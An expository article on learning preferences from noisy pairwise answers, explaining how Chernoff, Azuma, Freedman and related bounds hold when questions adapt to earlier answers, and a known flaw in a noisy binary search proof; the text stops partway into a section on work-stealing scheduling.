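# Learning preferences from noisy answers, and how Chernoff bounds limit the risk of being misled

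## Asking about preferences when some answers are wrong

Preference learning means finding out what a person wants from the choices that person makes or reports. Often the learner, usually a computer program, can pick its own questions, such as which of two flats, screen settings or draft replies the person likes better. People answer such questions quickly and get some wrong because they misread, tire, or guess between options that seem nearly equal. If the learner treats every answer as correct, its conclusions can end up far from the person's actual preferences, but repeating every question many times uses up the respondent's patience.

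Chernoff bounds are the main tools for working out how many answers a learner needs before the chance of a wrong conclusion drops below a chosen level. These inequalities limit the probability that a count of random events (here, wrong answers) lands far from its expected value. Their textbook form requires independent events. A learner that chooses each question based on earlier answers may violate that independence, so the theory needs versions that hold without it.

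### One person, 1,024 options

Suppose a person's favourite screen brightness lies somewhere on a scale from 1 to 1,024, and the person likes a setting less the farther it is from the favourite in either direction. Comparing two neighbouring settings then shows which side the favourite is on. Someone who prefers 512 to 513, for example, has a favourite at 512 or below. Binary search compares the two settings in the middle of the remaining range, discards the half that can't contain the favourite, and repeats. Ten comparisons reduce 1,024 options to one. No scheme of yes-or-no questions can guarantee the result in nine, because nine answers form only 512 different patterns. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* (Emamjomeh-Zadeh, Kempe and Singhal, 2015) proves that log₂ n questions also suffice for n options that form a network, where each answer points along a shortest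 path to the target.

If the favourite is 300 and the first answer is wrong, the search discards settings 1 to 512. The other nine answers are all "lower", which is correct, so the search ends at 513, 213 places from the favourite. No contradiction appears, because binary search never returns to the half it discarded. If only the last answer had been wrong, the search would have ended one place from the favourite.

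If each answer is wrong with probability 0.2, independently of the others, all ten are right with probability 0.8¹⁰, about 0.107. Plain binary search therefore misses the favourite about 89% of the time.

An error rate of 0.2 is plausible for human judgments. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots use personal memories, ten participants compared pairs of chatbot responses and judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 repeats, or 68%. Two independent answers with error rate 0.2 would also agree 68% of the time, because both are right with probability 0.64 and both are wrong with probability 0.04. Agreement was 73.9% where the first verdict had been "much better" and 58.6% where it had been "slightly better", which correspond to error rates of about 0.15 and 0.29. However, the sample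 is small, some of the reversals may be real changes of mind, and a retest can't detect a mistake that someone makes the same way twice.

### Terms

A *preference query* is a question about what the respondent prefers, usually which of two options is better. The *history* is all the questions and answers so far, and an *adaptive procedure* uses the history to choose each question. Binary search is adaptive because its second question falls near 256 or near 768, depending on the first answer. The procedure in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) is also adaptive, since it uses all the labels collected so far to decide which pair of responses a human annotator should compare next. A questionnaire with a fixed list of questions is not adaptive at all, and procedures that send out questions in batches fall in between. *Searching games with errors*, a survey by Pelc (2002),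 covers batch procedures among many other variants.

The *response indicator* Xₜ is 1 if the t-th answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, so X₁ + … + X_T is the number of wrong answers among the first T. The learner never sees these indicators, but they are used in the analysis, and most guarantees in this field reduce to statements about their sum.

The *error rate* p is the probability that an answer is wrong. It must be below 1/2, because at 1/2 the answers are no more informative than coin tosses. The *margin* ε = 1/2 − p is how far the error rate is below 1/2. Some works, including that of Emamjomeh-Zadeh and colleagues, use p for the probability of a correct answer, so an error rate of 0.2 appears there as p = 0.8.

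The *failure probability* δ is the largest probability of failure we allow the procedure. The *query complexity* of a task is the number of questions needed to reach the goal with failure probability at most δ. We will use the brightness example for comparisons throughout, with 1,024 candidates, p = 0.2 (so ε = 0.3) and δ = 0.01.

### Two ways to fail, and how to add them up

A procedure has a *correctness failure* when it returns a wrong result, and an *efficiency failure* when it needs more questions than its stated budget. *Local Search with Correlated Randomness* (Xu, 2026) separates the two for noisy search, where an algorithm "must not only finish but return the right answer".

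The risk depends on how the procedure ends. With a fixed budget of 60 questions, for example, the learner always stops at question 60, and the only risk is a wrong result. With a stopping rule, the learner continues until the evidence looks strong enough. Easy cases then end early, but the number of questions becomes random, and an unlucky run of errors can make it much larger than planned. In *Noisy searching*, Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański (2021) prove a bound on the number of questions for a fixed budget and on the expected number for a stopping rule. A bound on the expected number guarantees less to any single respondent, because an average of 50 questions still allows an occasional session of 500.

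To control both failures at once, a designer can allow each a probability of 0.005. The total is then at most 0.01, by the *union bound*: the probability that at least one of several bad events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities,

P(A₁ or … or Aₘ) ≤ P(A₁) + … + P(Aₘ).

The union bound does not require independence, so it is safe for adaptive procedures. Feige, Raghavan and colleagues (1994) use it in a typical way in *Computing with Noisy Information*. To find the largest of N numbers, they repeat each comparison until the majority verdict is wrong with probability at most δ/N, then add up the failure probabilities of all the verdicts.

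The union bound's accuracy depends on how rare the bad events are. If ten independent events each have probability 0.001, the probability that at least one occurs is 0.00996, and the bound is 0.01. For ten raw answers with an error rate of 0.2, the bound is 2, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. The learner therefore has to make each verdict reliable before adding the error probabilities.

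### Where the errors come from

Every guarantee rests on an assumption about the errors, and five assumptions recur.

- The error rate is constant. Each answer is wrong with probability exactly p, independently of everything else.
- The error rate is at most p whatever the history. It may drift from question to question, even in reaction to earlier answers, so long as it never exceeds p. Richtárik and Mahran (2026), in *Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle*, make this assumption when they minimise a function using only noisy comparisons of its values.
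- Errors become more likely as the two options get closer in value.
- The respondent gives the same answer, right or wrong, every time the same question comes up. Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults*, note that perfect sorting is then impossible.
- The respondent may lie deliberately, but at most k times.

Whether the error rate is constant or only bounded changes what a procedure can do. Feige and colleagues point out that errors of a fixed, known frequency can help, because the learner can use them as a source of random coin tosses. A respondent whose error rate is only bounded may answer everything correctly, which leaves the learner without that source. The bounded version is more believable for human respondents, because their attention varies. Xu assumes even less, limiting only the probability of whole sequences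 of errors, so a run of wrong answers may be certain given what came before.

The usual formula for errors that depend on closeness is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each option a a numerical score r(a) and sets

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b)))).

A score gap of ln 4, about 1.39, gives an error rate of 0.2, while a gap of 0.1 gives 0.475, barely better than guessing. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) describe the model as the predominant approach in preference learning and work out when it can hold. The odds of a beating b must equal a ratio h(a)/h(b), where h depends on one option at a time. So if a beats b at 4 to 1 and b beats c at 4 to 1, a must beat c at 16 to 1. The model cannot represent someone who prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a.

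Closeness matters on the brightness scale too. In *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026), an answer is more reliable when the two options differ more in their squared distance from the person's ideal point. With the favourite at 300, that difference is 425 for the pair 512 and 513 but only 1 for the pair 299 and 300. Under such a model, the disastrous first mistake is rare, but answers become unreliable as the search nears the favourite.

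### What one noisy answer is worth

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, the amount that halves the candidates. Noise takes away part of it. *Binary entropy* measures the uncertainty of an event with probability p, in bits:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The entropy H(p) is 0 when p = 0 and 1 when p = 1/2. The *information per answer*, I(p) = 1 − H(p), is the most that one answer with error rate p can reveal on average. For p = 0.2, the entropy is about 0.722, so I(0.2) is about 0.278 bits, compared with the full bit per answer that binary search relies on.

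Singling out one of 1,024 candidates takes 10 bits, which suggests dividing 10 by I(p):

| Error rate p | Margin ε | I(p), in bits | 10 / I(p), in questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.531 | 19 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.278 | 36 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.119 | 84 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.029 | 344 |

When the margin is small, I(p) is close to 2.9ε², so halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of questions, as the last two rows show.

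*Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) treats the search as sending a message of log₂ n bits through a noisy channel, so the number of questions needed is about log₂ n divided by the channel's capacity, I(p). *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) contains a matching lower limit: with a constant error rate, any procedure that fails with probability at most δ needs on average about (1 − δ) log₂ n / I(p) questions, apart from terms that matter less as n grows. The factor 1 − δ appears because a procedure can use up most of its permitted failures by sometimes asking nothing and returning a wrong answer, which saves a share of about δ of the questions. For the yardstick example, the limit is still about 36 questions, but a procedure that must be right 99% of the time will probably need noticeably more, because the neglected terms are not small at n = 1,024.

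### Asking questions versus proposing answers

So far, the learner has chosen a pair of items and the person has picked one of them. *A General Framework for Robust Interactive Learning* (Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe, 2017) uses the term *interactive learning* for a setting where the learner can only propose a complete model, such as a full ranking of search results, rather than ask direct questions. The user either accepts the model or points out a mistake. A correction can give the learner more than one bit of information, because the user selects it from many possible corrections, but the learner loses control over what it finds out.

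Errors can also slow learning more when the learner doesn't choose the questions. In *Sorting from Counterexamples*, Alon, Moran and Moran (2026) study a learner that proposes rankings of n items and is told after each one about a pair in the wrong order. At most k of these corrections are false. The optimal number of rounds is of order n log n + nk, so each false correction adds about n rounds. If the learner could predict the order of each pair separately, without fitting the predictions into one ranking, it would need only order n log n + k rounds. Chernoff bounds are useful whether or not the learner chooses the questions, but the procedures below are for learners that do.

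### Origins

The problem began as a parlour game, which the Hungarian mathematician Alfréd Rényi described in 1961. One player thinks of something and the other must find it by asking yes-or-no questions, but a given percentage of the answers are wrong. In his 1976 autobiography, Stanisław Ulam proposed a similar game in which one player must find a number between one and a million while the other may lie "once or twice". Pelc concludes that the two men had the idea independently and that Rényi was first. Many papers of the 1980s and 1990s still credited only Ulam, including Pelc's own, as he admits with regret.

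Engineers met the same problem in communication. In 1963, Michael Horstein considered a sender who transmits a number over a noisy line and can see what the receiver got. With each bit, the sender tells the receiver whether the number lies above or below the median of the receiver's current beliefs, which amounts to answering a well-chosen question. *An Interval Estimation Problem for Controlled Observations* (Burnashev and Zigangirov, 1974) studies a statistical version of the problem, in which an experimenter chooses where to measure and the probabilities of the results depend on whether an unknown quantity between 0 and 1 lies above or below the measuring point.

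Feige and colleagues brought random errors into the theory of algorithms in 1994. They showed that noisy binary search needs a number of comparisons of order log(n/δ). They also found that noise makes some tasks harder by a larger factor than others. Finding the maximum of n numbers takes order n log(1/δ) comparisons, whereas sorting them takes order n log(n/δ). Their model, in which the error rate is constant and questions can be repeated freely, remains a standard one. *A Unified Lower Bound on the Noisy Query Complexity of Boolean Functions* (Gu, Li and Xu, 2026) uses it to prove the first lower bound for arbitrary yes-or-no functions that goes beyond the trivial one, which is that noisy questions cannot be easier than exact ones.

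## Chernoff bounds when each question depends on earlier answers

Let S_T be the sum of the response indicators X₁ to X_T. With an error rate of 0.2, a session of 200 answers contains 40 wrong ones on average. Suppose a search procedure always finds the person's favourite if fewer than 30% of the answers are wrong. It can then fail only if at least 60 answers are wrong, which has probability 0.0005 if the answers are independent. Chernoff bounds overstate such probabilities somewhat, but they give formulas for how fast the risk falls as T grows, and their proof needs only one change when the questions depend on earlier answers.

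### The proof for independent answers

The proof starts from *Markov's inequality*: if Y is never negative, then P(Y ≥ y) ≤ E[Y]/y. Applied to the count itself, this gives a bound of 40/60, or 0.67. Chernoff's method gets a much smaller bound by applying the inequality to an exponential of the count.

Pick any λ > 0. The count reaches a exactly when e^(λS_T) reaches e^(λa), so

P(S_T ≥ a) ≤ e^(−λa) · E[e^(λS_T)].

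The exponential of a sum is a product, and for independent variables the expectation of a product is the product of the expectations. Each factor e^(λXₜ) equals e^λ with probability p and 1 otherwise, so

E[e^(λS_T)] = (1 − p + p·e^λ)^T.

Every positive λ gives a valid bound, and the last step is to find the λ that gives the smallest. Write the threshold as a = qT, where q is a share of wrong answers above p. Setting the derivative to zero gives e^λ = q(1 − p) / (p(1 − q)), which is about 1.71 for p = 0.2 and q = 0.3. The bound becomes

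P(S_T ≥ qT) ≤ e^(−T·D(q‖p)), where D(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

D(q‖p) is the *relative entropy* between two coins, one with probability q of heads and one with probability p. It is zero when q = p and increases as the difference between q and p grows. For q = 0.3 and p = 0.2 it is 0.0282, so the chance of 60 or more errors in 200 answers is at most 0.0036, about seven times the exact value. To reduce the bound to δ, the learner needs T ≥ ln(1/δ)/D(q‖p) answers, which is 164 in this example when δ = 0.01.

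### Two simpler forms

The relative entropy is awkward to work with by hand, and most papers use one of two weaker bounds. The *additive* form, also known as Hoeffding's inequality, follows from the fact that D(q‖p) ≥ 2(q − p)². (The second derivative of D in q is 1/(q(1 − q)), which is never below 4.) If x is the number of errors beyond the expected pT, then

P(S_T ≥ pT + x) ≤ e^(−2x²/T).

The *multiplicative* form measures the excess relative to the expected number μ = pT. Since 1 + y ≤ e^y for every y, each factor 1 + (e^λ − 1)p in the proof is at most e^((e^λ − 1)p), and the product is at most e^((e^λ − 1)μ). Aspnes (2020), in *Notes on Randomized Algorithms*, points out that the individual error rates have now vanished and only their sum matters. Choosing λ = ln(1 + r) gives

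P(S_T ≥ (1 + r)μ) ≤ (e^r / (1 + r)^(1 + r))^μ ≤ e^(−r²μ/(2 + r)).

The two forms can give very different bounds. Suppose 1,000 answers each have an error rate of 0.01, as might happen if each answer is the majority verdict of several repeats. The expected number of errors is 10. For the probability of 30 or more errors, the additive form, with x = 20, gives a bound of e^(−0.8), or about 0.45. The multiplicative form, with r = 2, gives e^(−10), which is below 0.00005.

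The additive form is so weak here because its exponent does not depend on p. It has to hold even for fair coin tosses, where the number of heads in 1,000 tosses has a standard deviation of about 16, so an excess of 20 is not unusual. At an error rate of 0.01, the standard deviation of the number of errors is only about 3.

At higher error rates, specifically whenever p exceeds 1/(2(2 + r)), the additive form gives the tighter bound. For 60 errors in 200 answers, where p = 0.2 and r = 0.5, p equals this threshold and both forms give 0.018.

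Counting the rarer kind of answer also gives a tighter multiplicative bound. "At least 60 wrong" is the same event as "at most 140 right", but counting right answers and using the form for unusually low counts, e^(−r²μ/2), gives a weak bound of 0.29, because 140 is just 12.5% below the expected 160.

### Conditioning on the history

The proof used independence in only one step, where it turned the expectation of a product into a product of expectations. That step can fail when questions are adaptive. Suppose the favourite in the brightness search is 300 and answers are less reliable near it. After a wrong first answer, the search compares 768 and 769, where a second mistake is unlikely. After a right one, it compares 256 and 257, where a mistake is more likely. The first two indicators are therefore dependent.

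The repair is to take the expectation one answer at a time, starting from the last. Let H be the history before answer T, together with the question the learner has just chosen. The person's preferences are fixed, so H determines all the earlier indicators, even though the learner cannot work them out. Given H, the factor e^(λS_{T−1}) is a known number, and

E[e^(λS_T)] = E[e^(λS_{T−1}) · E[e^(λX_T) | H]].

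If the last answer is wrong with probability at most p whatever the history, the inner expectation is at most 1 − p + p·e^λ. This constant comes out of the outer expectation and leaves E[e^(λS_{T−1})], to which the same argument applies. After T rounds the result is

E[e^(λS_T)] ≤ (1 − p + p·e^λ)^T.

This is the same bound as for independent answers, so the rest of the proof is unchanged. The relative-entropy, additive and multiplicative forms all hold for adaptive questions with the same constants. They require only that each answer, given the history, is wrong with probability at most p. This condition has to hold only until the number of wrong answers reaches the threshold, because later answers cannot lower that number.

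A cap on the error rate bounds the chance of too many errors but not the chance of too few, since the respondent may err less often than the cap allows. Bounding the chance of too few errors would also require a lower limit on the error rate.

S_t − pt, the number of errors beyond the allowance so far, is a *supermartingale*, which is a random sequence whose expected next value, given the history, is at most its current value. If the expected next value always equals the current one, the sequence is a *martingale*. Much of the literature states its bounds for such sequences. *The triangle-free process* (2008), a paper on random graphs, gives the relative-entropy bound in these terms and notes that Hoeffding's original result for martingales extends easily to supermartingales.

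### Comparison with independent coins

Aspnes proves the adaptive bound differently, using a *coupling*, which builds two random processes together so that one never exceeds the other. Each answer gets an independent coin that lands heads with probability p. On tails, the answer is right. On heads, it is wrong with probability P(Xₜ = 1 | history)/p. If p = 0.2 and the person would err with probability 0.05 at this point in the session, the coin lands heads one time in five and one head in four becomes an error, which gives the required 0.05.

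The simulated answers have exactly the same joint distribution as the real ones, and an error never occurs without a head. So the number of errors is at most the number of heads, and

P(S_T ≥ a) ≤ P(at least a heads in T independent tosses).

This bound is stronger than any of the formulas above because its right-hand side is an exact binomial probability, which a designer can compute and use directly. For 60 or more errors in 200 adaptive answers, it gives 0.0005 instead of 0.0036. Because the comparison holds for every answer, it also bounds the probability of other events, such as ten errors in a row.

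*Probabilistic Tools for the Analysis of Randomized Optimization Heuristics* (2018) states the general principle that if each variable stays below an independent counterpart in this sense, whatever came before, then every upper-tail bound for the independent sum also holds for the original sum. The construction also works in reverse. *Maker playing against an invisible Breaker* (2025) starts from trials that succeed with probability at least p and discards some successes at random so that each trial succeeds with probability exactly p. If a person answers each question correctly with probability at least 0.8, whatever came before, this leaves independent trials that each succeed with probability 0.8. The person's actual number of correct answers is at least the number of successes that remain.

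### Azuma's inequality and a factor of four

Coupling with coins suits a count of errors. *Azuma's inequality* applies to any supermartingale Z whose steps have limited size. If step t never moves Z by more than cₜ in either direction, then

P(Z_T − Z₀ ≥ x) ≤ e^(−x² / (2(c₁² + … + c_T²))).

The proof again conditions on the history one step at a time, but it now also uses Hoeffding's lemma. Among all steps X with mean zero and size at most c, a fair toss between −c and +c gives the largest expected value of e^(λX), which is at most e^(λ²c²/2).

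To use Azuma's inequality here, let Zₜ = Sₜ − pt. An error raises Z by 1 − p and a right answer lowers it by p, so every step has size at most 1. *The Multiplicative Version of Azuma's Inequality, with an Application to Contention Analysis* (Kuszmaul and Qi, 2021) states the usual corollary, which sets each cₜ to 1 and gives the bound e^(−x²/(2T)). Its exponent is a quarter of the one in the additive Chernoff bound, e^(−2x²/T). For 60 errors in 200 answers, the bound rises from 0.018 to 0.37. To bring the risk down to 0.01, a learner would need 231 answers using the additive Chernoff bound and 922 using this version of Azuma's inequality.

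Adaptivity is not to blame for this loss. The two possible values of a step, −p and 1 − p, are exactly 1 apart, but the symmetric condition allows for anything between −1 and 1, an interval of length 2. The exponent depends on the squared length, hence the four. Setting cₜ to 1 − p, the true maximum, recovers part of the loss: at p = 0.2 the exponent is then too small by a factor of 2.56. The *range form* of the inequality recovers all of it. If step t always lies in an interval of length ℓₜ, then

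P(Z_T − Z₀ ≥ x) ≤ e^(−2x² / (ℓ₁² + … + ℓ_T²)).

When every interval has length 1, this is the additive Chernoff bound. The interval may shift with the history as long as its length stays fixed, an observation Aspnes credits to the mathematician Colin McDiarmid. So we can subtract the actual error rate at each step instead of the cap p.

A second factor of four can appear in bounds for supermartingales. Aspnes splits each step into a predictable downward drift and a remainder with mean zero. Removing the drift may double the size of the step, so his bound has 8 instead of 2 in the denominator. Kuszmaul and Qi's proof method avoids this by bounding the exponential of a step by a straight line. For positive λ, the expected value of that line is largest when the drift is zero, so downward drift cannot weaken the bound.

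Azuma's inequality is most useful when errors have different weights, for instance because the learner relies on some answers more than others. In *Fourier Growth of Parity Decision Trees*, Girish, Tal and Wu (2021) prove a version in which each step is a mean-zero variable of size at most 1, multiplied by a weight that the history determines. If the squared weights never add up to more than U, the probability that the sum ever reaches distance x from zero is at most 2e^(−x²/(4U)). If the squared weights add up to more than U with probability η, the bound increases by η.

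To prove this extension, Girish and colleagues set every step to zero from the moment the weights would exceed U. The altered process stays within the limit by construction, and it differs from the real one with probability at most η. This avoids the common mistake of conditioning on the event that the weights stay within U, since a martingale may no longer be a martingale under such a condition. In a preference session, knowing that the weights stayed within U to the end changes the probability that any particular answer was wrong.

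### Low error rates and an error budget

The range form of Azuma's inequality has the same weakness as the additive Chernoff bound: for 30 errors in 1,000 answers at error rate 0.01, it gives 0.45. Kuszmaul and Qi fix this with a multiplicative version. Let each variable lie between 0 and c, and let its expected value given the earlier ones be at most aₜ. With μ = a₁ + … + a_T, the sum reaches (1 + r)μ with probability at most

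e^(−r²μ / ((2 + r)c)).

For response indicators c = 1, and the bound is the multiplicative Chernoff bound again. The figure of 0.00005 therefore survives adaptive questioning.

Kuszmaul and Qi write that they knew of no earlier explicit statement of the inequality, and they present its proof as a routine combination of two known proofs. For variables that are always 0 or 1, Aspnes's coupling lemma gives the same bound. Their theorem also covers quantities with values between 0 and 1, such as the severity of a mistake.

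The multiplicative inequality grew out of an error in a well-known analysis of how parallel processors share work. In simplified form, a player throws balls into P bins and may decide each throw based on the earlier ones. The original proof assumed that ball 1 lands on top of any k given balls with probability at most 1/P^k. But the player can keep throwing the other balls until they all share a bin, then throw ball 1. One ball leaves the bin in the meantime, and ball 1 lands on the remaining P − 2 with probability about 1/P, rather than the assumed bound of 1/P^(P−2). The multiplicative inequality avoids this problem because it needs only the conditional expectation, and the next ball lands on fewer than one other ball on average, whatever the player has done so far.

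A learner can similarly decide when to ask hard questions. Suppose that in a session of 1,000 questions, at most 100 compare nearly equal options, and the learner chooses when to ask these as it goes along. The person errs with probability 0.3 on these and 0.02 on the rest. Bounding every error probability by 0.3 would give a limit of 300 expected errors, which is far too high. The error probabilities add up to at most 100 × 0.3 + 900 × 0.02 = 48, however the session goes.

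Kuszmaul and Qi show that the same bound holds when an adversary chooses the distribution of each variable after seeing all earlier outcomes, provided the conditional means never total more than μ. For response indicators, let pₜ be the error rate of answer t given the history. The factor for that answer is at most e^((e^λ − 1)pₜ). The product of these upper bounds depends only on the sum of the rates, so it doesn't matter which answers the adversary gives higher error rates. In the example, 78 or more errors have probability at most 0.0008, while the range form of Azuma's inequality gives a bound of 0.17 for the same excess of 30.

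The budget has to hold for every possible sequence of questions and answers. An average total of 48 is not enough, because the sessions with unusually many hard questions may be the ones that go wrong.

Algorithm designers now use the inequality as a standard tool. For example, *Faster Dynamic (Δ+1)-Coloring Against Adaptive Adversaries* (2025) restates it for both unusually high and low sums to handle an opponent who reacts to the algorithm's earlier choices.

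### Freedman's inequality

An answer with error rate pₜ has variance pₜ(1 − pₜ), which is 0.16 at an error rate of 0.2 and 0.0099 at 0.01. *Freedman's inequality* uses these variances directly. Let Y_k be the number of errors among the first k answers minus the sum of their conditional error rates, and let W_k be the sum of their conditional variances. Then

P(Y_k ≥ x and W_k ≤ σ² for some k) ≤ e^(−(x²/2) / (σ² + x/3)).

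*Freedman's inequality for matrix martingales* (Tropp, 2011) gives the general statement, in which the steps of the martingale are at most R and the term x/3 becomes Rx/3. The bound behaves like the tail of a normal distribution with variance σ² when x is small compared with σ², but it falls more slowly when x is large, because the term x/3 dominates. The words "for some k" mean that the bound covers every moment of the session, so it still holds when the learner chooses when to stop.

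The proof uses the quantity e^(λY_k − g(λ)W_k), where g(λ) = e^λ − λ − 1. This quantity is a supermartingale that starts at 1, so its expected value never exceeds 1. When Y_k first reaches x while W_k is still at most σ², the quantity is at least e^(λx − g(λ)σ²). The probability of this happening is therefore at most e^(−λx + g(λ)σ²). Choosing λ = ln(1 + x/σ²) minimizes this bound, and a small simplification then gives the stated form.

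If every answer has an error rate of at most p, each variance is at most p(1 − p), because p is below 1/2. For 200 answers with p = 0.2, σ² is 32, and the chance of 60 or more errors is at most 0.0057, less than a third of the additive form's bound. In the example with 100 hard questions, the variances total at most 38.64, and the bound on the chance of 78 or more errors falls from 0.0008 to 0.0001.

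Fan, Grama and Liu (2011), in *Hoeffding's inequality for supermartingales*, sharpen Freedman's bound further. Their inequality needs only an upper limit on each step and a limit on the total conditional variance. For independent variables it reduces exactly to Hoeffding's strongest result, which is the relative-entropy bound when the error rate is fixed. *Large Deviations Inequalities for Unequal Probability Sampling Without Replacement* (2024) compares the inequalities and notes that Fan, Grama and Liu's implies the Chernoff–Hoeffding, Azuma–Hoeffding and Freedman bounds. Its formula is more complicated, and papers on noisy questions mostly use the simpler bounds.

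All the figures below hold for adaptive questions, provided that no answer has an error rate above p given the history.

| Bound | 60 or more errors in 200 answers, p = 0.2 | 30 or more errors in 1,000 answers, p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial probability, by coupling | 0.0005 | 0.0000002 |
| Relative entropy | 0.0036 | 0.000002 |
| Freedman | 0.0057 | 0.000006 |
| Multiplicative | 0.018 | 0.00005 |
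| Additive, or Azuma in range form | 0.018 | 0.45 |
| Azuma with steps of size at most 1 | 0.37 | 0.82 |

### When every question has the same error rate

Many papers on noisy search apply the ordinary Chernoff bound for independent variables even though their questions depend on earlier answers. This is correct if the error rate is exactly p for every question and every history. Take any pattern of right and wrong answers over T questions, with k wrong ones. Its probability is the product of the conditional probabilities along the way. Each wrong answer contributes p and each right answer contributes 1 − p, whatever came before, so the pattern has probability

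p^k · (1 − p)^(T − k).

Independent coins give the same formula, so the indicators X₁, …, X_T are independent and S_T is exactly binomial.

We can imagine that someone tosses T coins before the session and seals the results in numbered envelopes. The result in envelope t determines whether answer t will be wrong. The learner can choose question t based on everything that has happened so far, but it cannot change what is in the envelope. The questions still depend on the errors, since one wrong answer can redirect the rest of a search.

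The argument fails if the error rate varies with the question, as it did for the pairs near to and far from the favourite brightness. The indicators may then be dependent, but a cap on the error rate still gives the upper-tail bounds. The argument also applies only to the full set of answers up to a fixed number T. If the learner selects a subset by looking at the answers, that subset can contain a very different share of errors.

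A bound on the total number of errors lets a proof about noisy search handle the search strategy separately from chance. *An Efficient Noisy Binary Search in Graphs via Median Approximation* (2020) first proves, without using probability, that the algorithm has found the target after τ questions if at most a share r of the answers were wrong, for some r above p. The paper assumes that errors are independent and that each has probability at most p, so the expected number of errors is at most pτ. By the coupling argument, the tail bound for error probability exactly p also applies here, and it shows that more than rτ errors are very unlikely. The search therefore succeeds with probability at least 1 − n^(−3), which for 1,024 candidates means a failure probability of at most about one in a billion.

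*A Framework for Searching in Graphs in the Presence of Errors* (2018) takes the same approach when answers are too unreliable for its error-tolerant strategy. It repeats each question until the majority answer is reliable enough, bounds the number of wrong majority answers, and then runs the strategy on the majority answers. For noisy binary search, this takes on the order of (log n + log(1/δ))/ε² questions, which matches the result of Feige and colleagues.

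## Counting only some of the answers

Proofs about noisy search often depend on how many wrong answers fell in one part of the scale, as well as on the total. Chernoff bounds apply to the total and to any group of answers that the analyst picks before the session, such as answers 1 to 50. But they don't automatically apply to a group defined by where the questions fell, because the learner chose those places in response to earlier answers, including the wrong ones. This difference is easy to miss, and two influential papers overlooked it.

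### Leaving after the first mistake

Suppose the favourite brightness is 300, and the learner keeps asking the person to compare 512 and 513 until the person answers "higher", then moves on to other settings. The right answer is "lower", so the learner moves on after the first wrong answer, without detecting that it is wrong.

Let N be the number of times it asks. N equals k when k − 1 right answers come before a wrong one, which has probability p(1 − p)^(k−1). Exactly one of the N answers is wrong, so the share of wrong answers is 1/N, and on average this is

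E[1/N] = Σ p(1 − p)^(k−1) / k = (p / (1 − p)) · Σ (1 − p)^k / k = p ln(1/p) / (1 − p).

The last step uses the series Σ y^k/k = ln(1/(1 − y)) with y = 1 − p. For p = 0.2 the result is about 0.40, twice the error rate. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, derive the same formula for an experiment that stops at its first success.

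The number of errors in this group is always 1, so it is not binomial. Ten independent answers would contain exactly one error with probability 0.27, but a group with N = 10 always contains exactly one. In a fifth of sessions N is 1, so the only answer in the group is wrong.

Each answer still had a 0.2 probability of being wrong when the learner asked for it. The average counts match that rate, because N averages 5 and the number of errors averages one. The distortion comes from averaging the shares, which gives a visit of one question as much weight as a visit of twenty.

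If the favourite were above 512, the same rule would make the learner leave at the first right answer, and the share of wrong answers would average 0.11. So the learner can't correct for the distortion without knowing which side the favourite is on, which is what it is trying to find out.

### A flaw in noisy binary search

*The Bayesian Learner is Optimal for Noisy Binary Search* (Ben Or and Hassidim, 2008) presents an algorithm for which the leading term in the number of questions, log₂ n / I(p), is the best possible. The algorithm keeps a probability for every candidate, asks about a candidate near the median of this distribution, and updates the probabilities after each answer. Once one candidate has a high enough probability, the algorithm narrows the search to the candidates around it.

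The proof must show that the favourite is probably close to i. Suppose it lies far to the left of i. Some candidate k between the favourite and i must then have a much lower probability than i, and only answers to questions between k and i can have caused that gap. The right answer to all of those questions is "lower", so the wrong answers must outnumber the right ones by some margin r. Ben Or and Hassidim treat these answers as independent trials and use a Chernoff bound to show that such a surplus is unlikely. This is Lemma 2.6 in the published paper and Lemma 2.5 in the preprints.

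Dereniowski and colleagues found the gap in this argument. The answers are independent in the order the learner receives them, but not after someone sorts them by position and picks out a stretch.

Two questions are enough to see the effect. With the favourite at 300 and an error rate of 0.2, the first question is at 512. If the answer is "lower", the median moves to 320. If it is "higher", the median moves to 704. The right answer to a question at any of these three points is "lower", because 300 is below all of them.

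- After a right first answer (probability 0.8), 512 is the higher of the two positions, and its answer is right.
- After a wrong first answer (probability 0.2), 512 is the lower position, and its answer is wrong.

The answer at the higher position is therefore right with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, and the answer at the lower position with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. These probabilities must average 0.8, the probability that a typical answer is right, but neither equals 0.8.

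The error can also go in the dangerous direction. The share of wrong answers to questions between 301 and 600 averages 0.28. If the first answer in this region is wrong, the search leaves the region, and that wrong answer is the only one recorded there, much as in the example of leaving after the first mistake.

Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański, in *Noisy (Binary) Searching*, a later version of their paper, give an even simpler illustration. The rightmost question of a session always has the answer "lower", because "higher" would have sent the next question further right. (The only possible exception is the very last question, which has no successor.)

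The main result still holds. Dereniowski and colleagues prove a bound on the expected number of questions that has the same leading term as the original but lacks its extra log log n term. They also correct a separate mistake about the expected running time. Their proof for a fixed number of questions does not single out a stretch of the scale. It uses a Chernoff bound on the errors among *all* answers to limit how far the favourite's weight can fall, and a supermartingale argument to limit the combined weight of the other candidates. A union bound then combines the two.

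### Waiting for a coincidence

The false product bound in the ball-throwing game comes from *Scheduling Multithreaded Computations by Work Stealing*, a 1999 paper by Blumofe and Leiserson. In their scheduler, an idle processor takes work from another chosen at random, and requests that reach the same processor at the same time have to queue. In the game, which models this queueing, a ball's delay is the number of balls already in the bin where it lands, and the proof needs a bound on the total delay over M throws.

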